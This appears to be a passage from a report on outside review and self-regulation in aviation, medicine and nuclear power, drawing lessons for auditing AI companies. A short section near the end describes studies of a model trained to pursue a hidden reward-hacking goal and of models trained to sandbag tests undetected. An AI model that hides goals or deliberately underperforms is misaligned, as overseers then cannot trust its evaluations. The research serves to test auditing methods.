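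Alternating weeks made the two groups of aircraft similar, an advantage most comparisons of company and government inspectors lack. But the FAA gave no figures in its announcement. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and that it would probably get its authority back if the results matched, so it had a strong reason to be strict. Unannounced rechecks, like those in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would better show how Boeing behaves now that the trial is over.

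Boeing has regained the power to say that an aircraft is fit for delivery. Airways points out that this doesn't mean Boeing is certifying the designs of the MAX or 787 again. But Boeing never completely lost its wider delegated authority, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025. Two of the inspector general's recommendations are still listed as open. One concerns the rule for certifying changes to older aircraft, under which Boeing obtained approval for the MAX.

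### Learning from accidents and near misses

Much of the credit for aviation's safety record goes to arrangements that find problems after a regulator has approved an aircraft. One is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that investigators could criticise the department and the FAA, which is part of it. The board publishes the causes it finds and makes recommendations. The FAA has to answer these, but the board can't order it to make changes.

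Separating investigation from regulation matters because the regulator may have contributed to the accident. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in Boston in 2013, the NTSB found that Boeing had failed to consider the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had failed to notice the omission. If the FAA had investigated, it would have had to criticise its own approval of the aircraft. The NTSB relies on manufacturers' engineers to help examine wreckage and data, but only its own staff do the final analysis.

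Accident investigators learn only from disasters and other serious events. In 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood when they could descend, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's pilots.

The FAA then set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 because it had aviation experts and no power to punish pilots. The FAA can still find that a pilot who files a report broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the breach was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

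Suppose a pilot nearly lands on a taxiway because its new lights look like those of a runway. Her report could change a procedure as follows:

1. She describes the event to NASA, whose analysts include retired pilots and air traffic controllers. They may phone her to ask what the lights looked like.
2. The analysts remove her name and other identifying details from the report and return the part of the form that proves she submitted it. She can show this to the FAA if it tries to penalise her.
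3. If the danger seems urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and the airport. Otherwise, the report goes into a database where analysts can look for similar cases.
4. If her airline has its own reporting program, a committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA discusses the event. The airline can check recorded flight data to see how many other crews lined up with the taxiway.
5. The airport changes the lights, the FAA revises the chart, or the airline tells its crews what to look for. Later flight data show whether the near misses have stopped.

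The flight data are important because the number of reports does not show how often harm occurs, which is also true of AI incidents. A joint program pools such data from many airlines, so an airline that has had one unusual landing approach can check whether its competitors have had many similar ones. Unions take part because their members supply the reports and would probably stop if managers used the reports to discipline them.

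The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, MCAS had pushed down the nose of the same MAX aircraft. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the tail controls, which saved them. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches that had solved the problem, so the crew of flight 610 had to discover the solution for themselves.

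Collecting reports is also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. That March, the NTSB reported 85 very close encounters between planes and helicopters there in a little over three years. The FAA had the data but closed the dangerous helicopter route only after the collision.

### What the accident rates can show

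American airlines had an exceptional safety record before the MAX crashes. From 2010 to 2018, one passenger died on an American airline. The United States had 10.5 to 11 million commercial flights a year, or nearly 100 million over that period. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At that rate, the United States would have had more than 30 fatal crashes.

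Over the 20 years to 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95%. Confidential reporting and independent investigation probably helped, but both had begun in the 1970s. Among other improvements, aircraft gained better warnings of nearby mountains and other planes, engines became more reliable, and airlines taught junior pilots to challenge their captains. These changes applied across most of the industry, so researchers have no comparable group of American airlines that went without one of them.

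Some of the credit could also belong to delegation, which the FAA expanded between 2005 and 2009, just before the safest decade in the industry's history. Anyone who cites that decade as proof that near-miss reporting works has to explain why it doesn't equally prove that manufacturers can check their own aircraft. The overall accident rate can't settle either claim. It can also encourage complacency, because fatal crashes are so rare that certification may get worse for years before the statistics show it. The House committee thinks this happened at both Boeing and the FAA.

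### Airlines that pass the industry's audit

A comparison between airlines looks more promising. Since 2003, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has run the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Outside auditors check an airline's flight operations, maintenance, training and management against a common set of standards. Airlines that pass join a public registry and must repeat the audit regularly to stay on it.

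IATA reported 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2018 for airlines on the registry and 2.16 for the others. Most of these accidents killed nobody. The audit may not be the reason for the difference, because airlines that apply tend to be bigger and richer, with newer aircraft and stricter national regulators, and an airline that expects to fail may never apply.

An invented example shows how selection alone could produce such a difference. Suppose the audit has no effect, and airlines have one accident per million flights in well-regulated countries and three elsewhere. If registered airlines make 95% of their flights in well-regulated countries and unregistered airlines make 30%, the registered airlines will have 1.1 accidents per million flights and the unregistered airlines 2.4. The registered airlines would seem more than twice as safe, as they do in the real figures.

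A fairer study would follow the same airlines before and after their first audit, and compare them with similar airlines in the same country that had not yet joined the registry. IATA requires its members to pass the audit, so some airlines must have joined the registry because they had to, which would reduce the selection problem. Without such a study, being on the registry is a useful sign that an airline is relatively safe, but weak evidence that the audit made it safer. It is also weak evidence of safety in areas the auditors don't examine. Ethiopian Airlines belonged to IATA when flight 302 crashed, and nobody could have expected an audit of the airline's operations to find a flaw in Boeing's software.

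### Which tasks aviation delegated safely

The evidence for delegation is best for routine checks of products that should all match an approved design. A regulator can repeat some of these checks to find out how reliable the delegates are. If a manufacturer wrongly passed 2% of its aircraft and inspectors rechecked ten a month at random, they would have about a 91% chance of examining at least one faulty aircraft within a year. Inspectors still need to look at the right stage of production, since nobody could see the missing bolts once the cabin wall was in place. The FAA said it returned the certificates to Boeing partly so that its inspectors could spend more time looking for problems earlier in manufacturing.

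Judging a new design is much harder to delegate. It happens only once in several years, so the regulator has no series of similar decisions to sample and may learn of a mistake only from a crash. The manufacturer's engineers can do most of the calculations, but the regulator needs enough expertise to decide for itself what is new and what could cause a disaster. It also has to review the design again if it changes, and hear directly from delegates who are worried. The FAA fell short on each of these with MCAS.

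Brundage and colleagues argue for outside audits of AI partly because companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. Aviation's experience supports their argument for new designs but is more encouraging about letting companies do routine checks themselves. That experience is hard to apply to AI, which has little equivalent of the production line. Every copy of a model is identical, so a regulator could delegate confirming that customers are using the version that passed its tests, but most of the remaining work is judging new designs.

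The EU's code of practice could allow a mistake like the one with MCAS, because it exempts models about as safe as one already assessed. Boeing presented MCAS in much the same way, as an addition to something the FAA already knew. If a developer claims the exemption and nobody at the AI Office can check the comparison, the developer decides how closely outsiders examine its model.

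## Whether expert reviewers find serious faults, as tested in medicine

An aviation regulator can delegate routine checks, but someone still has to examine a new design and find its faults. Medical researchers have tested how well experts find faults when judging scientific papers, patients' records, hospitals and new drugs. Individual experts missed more faults than supporters of expert review would probably like.

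### Errors planted in medical papers

The most direct way to measure reviewers is to plant faults in a paper and count how many they report. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent the same three to every reviewer. They randomly assigned the reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught course or no training.

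Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. The error they noticed most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a study assigns patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't reject a paper had spotted it. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so it can't have been unusual to find four or five errors, or only one.

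The trial's main weakness is that it counted only the errors reviewers wrote down, and they may have noticed more. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But this can't fully explain the low counts. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) report in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* that rejection was the right recommendation for the test papers, and that reviewers who didn't recommend it found fewer errors than those who did. Some reviewers also dropped out, leaving between 418 and 522 for each paper. If careless reviewers were more likely to drop out, the true averages are lower.

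Other research suggests that reviewers also miss most real errors, which might be easier to find than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. In an experiment cited in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers didn't realise that the results of a made-up paper did not support its conclusions.

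Reviewers may also check favorable results less carefully. Emerson and colleagues sent out two versions of an invented paper that differed only in whether the treatment had an effect. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no effect and rated the methods higher in the version that reported one, although the methods were identical. Reviewers of an AI company's safety argument could also be less careful if it reaches the conclusion they hope for.

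Training reviewers doesn't seem to solve the problem. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found 10 studies of such training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Readers can learn from METR's reviews of AI risk reports which faults METR found, but not how many it missed.

### Doctors who read the same records

Doctors also review one another's treatment of patients. When a patient gets worse after leaving hospital, a reviewer may read the case notes and decide whether medical care or the disease was to blame. Researchers have no definitive answer to check these judgments against, so they usually measure whether reviewers agree. Agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, but if two doctors disagree about whether care caused the harm, one of them must be wrong.

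The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two reviewers always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose each of two doctors blames medical care in 40% of cases. By chance, they would agree on 52% of the cases (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). With a kappa of 0.31, they would agree on about 67%.

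In 1992, Goldman reviewed the existing studies and concluded in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that doctors agreed about the quality of care only slightly more than chance would predict. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites an average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.31 from a meta-analysis by Goldman, and a range of 0.32 to 0.70 from a review by Lilford and colleagues. The studies behind these figures asked different questions about different records, so the figures are only a rough guide. Kappa can also be low even when reviewers rarely disagree, if nearly all the cases fall into the same category.

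Reviewers' backgrounds may account for some of the disagreement. *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) examined the records of 313 frail older adults. Judgements about how staff had cared for them all had a reliability of 0.40 or lower, and reviewers from different professions were biased in different ways. A panel drawn from one profession might therefore agree more but share a bias.

In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (2012), Forster, Taljaard and colleagues had 30 American and Canadian doctors read the same 319 reports on patients who had developed problems after leaving hospitals in Ontario. The most sceptical doctor blamed medical care in 22 cases and the least sceptical in 218. All 30 agreed in seven cases, each time that care was not to blame. The median kappa for pairs of doctors was 0.26. Neither experience of reviewing records nor years since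 medical school explained the differences.

Forster and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate the doctors' accuracy from their patterns of agreement. The average doctor identified about 64% of the cases in which care had caused the harm, though individual doctors ranged from 6% to 93%. In the other cases, the average doctor correctly judged that care was not the cause about 83% of the time. The main weakness of these estimates is that the model infers the truth from the doctors' own judgments. If most of them share a mistaken belief about what causes harm, the model will treat that belief as correct and underestimate the accuracy of the few who reject it.

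An official review process can miss more than its individual reviewers do. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, used peer review organisations to look for poor care in hospital records. When researchers rechecked one organisation's work, they found that it had correctly passed 95% of the acceptable records but caught only 11% of the substandard ones. The initial screen had passed about two-thirds of the substandard records, so better doctors at the next stage wouldn't have caught them.

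### What extra reviewers add

The obvious remedy for missed faults is to use several reviewers. If each reviewer finds a given fault with probability p, independently of the others, then all n reviewers miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the BMJ trial, the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, or about 29%. At that rate, three independent reviewers would have about a 36% chance (0.71³) of all missing a given fault. It would take seven to have a 90% chance that at least one found it.

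But reviewers tend to miss the same things. Those in the BMJ trial found biased randomisation more often than any other error and were particularly poor at finding errors concerning a study's context. A second reviewer was therefore likely to repeat some of the first one's findings. Suppose that people with the same training can't see 40% of faults, and that each has a 48% chance of finding any of the rest. One reviewer still finds 29% of faults overall, but extra reviewers add much less.

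| Number of reviewers | Chance that at least one finds the fault, if they miss independently | The same chance, if none of them can see 40% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% |
| 3 | 64% | 52% |
| 5 | 82% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |

In the right-hand column, a sixth reviewer with the same training would raise the chance of finding a given fault only from 58% to 59%. An outsider would raise it to 70%. This outsider is no better on average, but has a 29% chance of finding any given fault, including those the others can't see. An AI company that already has several reviewers who specialise in loss of control would therefore probably gain more from adding a biologist or a fraud investigator than another such specialist.

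Forster and colleagues' model also assumes that the doctors' mistakes are independent of one another. As a result, if 14 of the 30 doctors blame medical care in a case, the model gives a probability of more than 99% that they are right, even though the other 16 disagree. The assumption is hard to believe of people who went to similar medical schools.

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. The average doctor in the Ontario study wrongly blamed medical care in about 17% of the cases where it wasn't at fault. If a panel of five blamed medical care whenever any one member did, and the doctors made their mistakes independently, the panel would be wrong in about 61% of those cases. Requiring reviewers to agree reduces false alarms but misses more faults. On the study's figures, all three doctors on a panel of three would have to blame medical care for us to be 95% sure that it caused the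 harm. One reviewer's suspicion should be enough to start an inquiry into an AI model, but a decision to block its release probably needs more support.

### Inspectors in hospitals

To receive Medicare payments, American hospitals must either pass a state agency's inspection or obtain accreditation from a private organisation that they choose and pay. About three-quarters choose accreditation, and the Joint Commission has more than 80% of the accreditation market.

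Between 2000 and 2002, state inspectors checked 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited and found serious deficiencies at 157. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that the Commission had not identified serious deficiencies at 123 of the 157, or 78%. The state inspectors could have been wrong about some of the deficiencies, and hospitals usually had advance notice of the Commission's visits until 2006. Even so, this is a poor result for experienced inspectors with full access to the building.

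*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared patient outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals and 1,063 state-inspected hospitals. The study used more than 4.2 million Medicare admissions and adjusted for differences between the patients and the hospitals.

| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
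| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the study's standard for statistical significance. The difference in medical deaths, about four per 1,000 patients, fell short of it but could be real. Every hospital had one kind of inspection or the other, so the study doesn't compare inspection with no inspection. It suggests that private accreditors paid by hospitals have little advantage over public inspectors but aren't clearly worse.

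The main weakness is that the two groups of hospitals were very different. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, points out that 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with about 36% of the accredited ones. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, but they had only four large state-inspected hospitals, so they could learn little about large hospitals. Pellegrini also argues that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. That is fair to the accreditors, but patients would presumably also like to know whether accreditation is linked to survival.

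Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, used a better comparison. The Joint Commission's inspectors now arrive without warning, so patients admitted that week should be much like those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Across 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, 7.03% of Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about 290 fewer deaths among nearly 245,000 patients. Major teaching hospitals had a larger drop of 0.38 points. Death rates returned to their earlier level after the inspectors left.

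The study's main weakness is that nobody knows what the staff did differently. Infections and several other measures of safety did not change significantly. Harvard Medical School's *Under scrutiny* reports the researchers' guess that people do better work when somebody is watching. If so, inspectors can save lives without finding anything, but they see a hospital at its best and may underestimate its usual problems. An AI company's staff could also be more careful than usual during a short visit, which is an argument for evaluators who stay for months.

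Experiments on inspection are rare. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* describes a Cochrane review of external inspection that found only two suitable studies and drew no firm conclusion. One was a randomised trial of accreditation in 20 South African public hospitals. The other tracked rates of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, before and after a British inspection programme began.

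Newer studies disagree about whether accreditation improves hospital care. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 15 studies that reported better outcomes for patients and five that didn't. But the favourable findings on deaths came from only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that deaths from heart attack and stroke fell in South Korean hospitals after they gained accreditation. It compared the same hospitals before and after, so better treatments could explain part of the fall. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) used a controlled comparison over time and found no significant improvement and a possible, unexplained rise in deaths.

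### Committees that advise on new drugs

Expert panels might do better than individual reviewers because their members can argue with one another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether to approve a drug. The committee hears from the manufacturer and the agency's staff, discusses the evidence in public and takes a vote, which the FDA doesn't have to follow.

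In 2023, Daval and colleagues reported that the FDA's decisions matched 88% of its advisory committees' votes, based on 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021. The agency approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. The FDA chooses which drugs to send to a committee, so the figures may not apply to other drugs.

The best-known disagreement between the FDA and its advisory committee concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. With more data, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, while the other did not. In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether it was reasonable to treat the favourable trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was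 uncertain and none said yes.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 because the drug removed a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had not voted on that argument. Three of its members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked with Daval on the count of votes. Medicare mostly refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024 without completing the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

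It is still hard to say whether the FDA or the committee was right, and a count of votes and decisions shows only that they disagreed. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, so the FDA's argument looks better now than it did in 2021. But the committee was judging aducanumab's own trials, and it may have been right that they didn't show a benefit.

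Agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees is also a poor measure of accuracy. In 1999 an advisory committee recommended the painkiller Vioxx, and the FDA approved it a month later. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. Committees and FDA staff look at much the same data, largely from the manufacturer, so a fault in the data can mislead both. The agency also picks the committee members and writes the questions they answer.

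To measure how accurately reviewers judge drugs, researchers would need to know how each drug turned out, including the rejected ones. They rarely find out, because few patients take a rejected drug. It is similarly difficult to measure the accuracy of experts who review AI models, because if a company delays a model on the reviewers' advice, nobody learns whether releasing it on schedule would have caused harm.

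### A planted-fault test for AI auditors

Planted faults avoid this difficulty because the researchers know the right answers. A trial of assigned auditors could use them to detect leniency, but they could also show how much honest, well-paid auditors miss. An AI version of the BMJ trial might work as follows:

1. Researchers prepare risk reports with flaws in the reasoning, company records with a few invented incidents among the real ones, and models trained to misbehave in particular ways.
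2. They leave some of the material unaltered, so that they can count false alarms as well as missed faults.
3. Several auditing organisations examine all of it separately, with the same access and the same amount of time.
4. People who don't know which organisation wrote which report count the faults in each.
5. The researchers publish the results for each type of fault, including the faults that every organisation missed.

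Ten teams given the same nine faults to find would have 90 chances to find one. If they succeeded in 30% of those, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points either way, or more if some teams were much better than others. The faults that all ten missed would show how far auditors share blind spots, which a single audit can't reveal.

Researchers have run small tests of this kind on AI models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This supports the auditors' argument for deep access, but the test involved only one fault and four teams, and the teams had reason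 to expect a fault.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and their collaborators published a more discouraging test later that year. One team trained some models to sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than they could. Another team couldn't reliably tell these models from ordinary ones. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, which produced false alarms.

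Neither test involved the records, interviews and written arguments that make up much of an audit. No published test seems to measure how many planted faults METR, Apollo or a commercial auditor finds in such evidence. Anthropic could start one with the METR employees who already work in its offices. METR's managers would agree to the test in advance, and Anthropic would add a few invented incidents to the records. Before METR published anything, Anthropic would tell it which incidents were invented.

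## Whether review without legal force changes conduct, as tested in nuclear power

Medicine's experiments measure how many faults reviewers find, but finding a fault doesn't reduce the danger if the company ignores it. Most outside reviewers of AI companies can only advise. The best-known example of advice that companies usually follow comes from American nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit, opened in 1979, and soon afterwards plant operators began paying it to inspect and criticise their plants, as they still do. INPO has no legal power to fine anyone or shut a reactor.

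### Why operators wanted others inspected

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Much the same fault had occurred 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there recognised the problem in time, but nobody had clearly warned the crew at Three Mile Island about it.

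The accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, temporarily shut other reactors of the same make. Utilities cancelled nearly 100 plants that they were planning or building, according to 2010 testimony by INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, reprinted in a study of nuclear workers' safety by the consultancy StoneTurn. High interest rates and slower growth in demand also contributed to the cancellations. But executives concluded that however well a utility ran its own plant, it could lose its licence because of an accident at another company's. The title of a book based on more than 100 interviews, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), reflects this lesson.

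A hypothetical example shows why this fear made utilities willing to police one another. Suppose a utility could cut its yearly risk of a serious accident by one in 1,000 for $5 million a year. If an accident would cost it $2 billion, the expected saving is only $2 million a year, so a utility that cares only about money won't pay. But if the accident would also cost 25 other utilities $400 million each, the expected saving for the whole industry is $12 million a year, which gives the other 25 reason to make the first one spend the money.

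American law made some of this shared cost explicit. The blogger Reddy explains that the Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to contribute after a major accident at any plant.

The industry had already planned the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when a presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident reported in October 1979. The commission said the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence, and that the regulator should set strict standards too. Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States joined INPO, and none has left.

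### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. In 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, INPO inspected each site about every two years, in the following way:

1. INPO assembles a team of about 20. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that inspection only. They spend two weeks studying data from the plant.
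2. The team spends two weeks on site. Its members watch how people operate and maintain the plant, how crews handle emergencies in a simulator and, where possible, how they start up or shut down the reactor. They also check whether staff find and correct their own mistakes.
3. The inspectors spend a week or two writing the report and discussing it with INPO's president. INPO briefs the utility's chief executive in person, in front of the managers responsible.
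4. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites get a 1, 40 to 50% get a 2, and 10 to 15% get a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.
5. The plant writes down how it will fix each problem. INPO watches weak plants more closely and arranges help from other utilities.
6. Once a year, INPO's president takes the 26 chief executives into a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

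The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the operators own jointly, covers damage to plants and losses from interruptions. Its staff can look at INPO's grades, and it charges highly rated plants less. Utilities have little practical choice about belonging to INPO, though the law doesn't require it, because a utility that left would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight and might lose its cover.

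INPO lacked some of these sources of pressure at first. Ellis said that some utilities ignored its findings during its first five years, when it sent its reports to the whole industry but gave no grades. Ungraded criticism from peers was not enough, even though the companies feared one another's accidents, and a group of senior executives then recommended tougher language and numerical ratings.

### Peach Bottom

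INPO's reputation for influence comes largely from Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported safety problems throughout the plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections, met the company's executives and sent increasingly detailed letters. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. According to the National Commission, INPO's concerns prompted the order. Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, but a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

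This is good evidence that reviewers without legal power can bring down a company's management, but weaker evidence that they can do so alone. INPO had pressed Philadelphia Electric for more than two years without getting the plant fixed. After the NRC's order, the company lost money every day the plant was shut and needed a plan that would satisfy the regulator. INPO's criticism then mattered much more, because it could help keep the plant closed. Through INPO, people who ran similar plants also judged that the company's managers were part of the problem, a judgement a regulator couldn't easily supply.

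INPO has rarely needed to call on the regulator so openly. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, counted only two occasions when INPO chose to reveal its assessment to the NRC. But operators know it can, and INPO and the NRC meet four times a year.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

American plants improved greatly after 1979. In the early 1980s, Ellis said, a typical plant generated 63% of its full-power output and shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010 it generated more than 91% and typically had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. StoneTurn also found that automatic shutdowns and activations of safety systems had each fallen by more than 90%.

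Fewer shutdowns probably mean less danger, since each one disturbs the reactor and relies on equipment that might fail. But people worry mainly about meltdowns, and the record on those is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems. American reactors had operated for about 400 reactor-years before the Three Mile Island accident, and for roughly another 3,000 by 2010 without a comparable one. Even if the risk had never changed, a single accident would have had about a 12% chance (400 out of 3,400) of falling in the first 400 reactor-years.

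It is also hard to know how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group. Other changes may also have contributed. After Three Mile Island the NRC demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans, operators gained experience, and some troubled plants closed. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more output. Any such model depends on an estimate of how the same plants would have performed without INPO.

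Changes of ownership explain some of the later gains. When states began to deregulate electricity in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the plants sold with changes at the others, and found that safety improved after the sales while generation increased. INPO can't account for this difference because it inspected both groups. The sales came too late to explain the improvements of the 1980s.

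Hausman's results suggest another reason operators were willing to take INPO's advice. She explains in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) that managers in a competitive market gain by avoiding safety incidents. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A reviewer who recommends better maintenance can therefore promise savings too, while an AI evaluator who recommends a slower training run usually can't.

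### What the reviewers missed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin layer of stainless steel still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The acid had been leaking for years. Staff had seen deposits of it and had repeatedly replaced filters clogged with rust.

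INPO's peer reviewers had deep access to the plant and had inspected it throughout this period, and the NRC had legal powers over it, but neither had made the company look under the deposits. NRC staff had considered ordering a shutdown by the end of 2001, but let the plant run until February. The agency's inspector general found that they did so largely to spare the owner money.

Other plants besides Davis-Besse also had serious problems. Between 2000 and 2010, the NRC issued five red findings, its most serious kind, at three plants, according to a list compiled by StoneTurn. INPO responded to Davis-Besse partly by paying more attention to attitudes and management, and published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004).

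The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) spread peer review to other countries after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a WANO member. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the plant, far higher than the plant could withstand. TEPCO ordered further study and didn't give the regulator the figure until 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

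WANO's reviewers had concentrated on how people operated plants, and hardly looked at whether the design could survive a rare natural disaster. A team watching a control-room crew wouldn't have learned about a calculation in the engineering department. WANO was founded after Chernobyl to prevent another nuclear disaster, but its members agreed to these sensible changes only after Fukushima. In October 2011, they agreed to widen the reviews to cover emergency planning, severe accidents, stored fuel and some aspects of design. They also agreed to review companies' headquarters, and to review each plant every four years instead of six, with a follow-up in between.

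### Missions that governments invite

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, also sends experts to nuclear plants, but only if the government invites them. A team of about a dozen people from other countries spends two to three weeks at the plant and makes recommendations. About 18 months later, a smaller team returns and judges whether the plant has resolved each problem, made satisfactory progress on it or made insufficient progress. The IAEA has typically reported that plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on more than 90% of the problems.

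This shows that plants often act on advice they have asked for, knowing the advisers will come back, but not that the advice would work on a plant whose government never invites a mission. The figure also counts unfinished but promising repairs together with finished ones, and it can't include dangers that the first team missed.

The IAEA reviews national regulators as well. In 2007, an IAEA mission judged that Japan's nuclear regulator was effectively independent of the agency that promoted nuclear power, although both belonged to the same ministry. After Fukushima, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the regulator had colluded with the industry. Following up the mission's recommendations more diligently would not have corrected its mistaken judgment about the regulator's independence.

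### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried peer pressure without INPO's inspectors, grades or insurer. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish between companies. The industry's trade association, which had about 180 members, launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made every member join.

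Responsible Care had more than 100 recommended practices but no targets for how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company assessed its own progress every year and had its chief executive sign the result. According to King and Lenox, a board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

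King and Lenox found no evidence that this approach worked. In one of their analyses, members cut pollution more slowly than other companies, and in another there was no statistically significant difference. But membership was voluntary, and the companies that found it hardest to cut pollution may have been the most eager to join.

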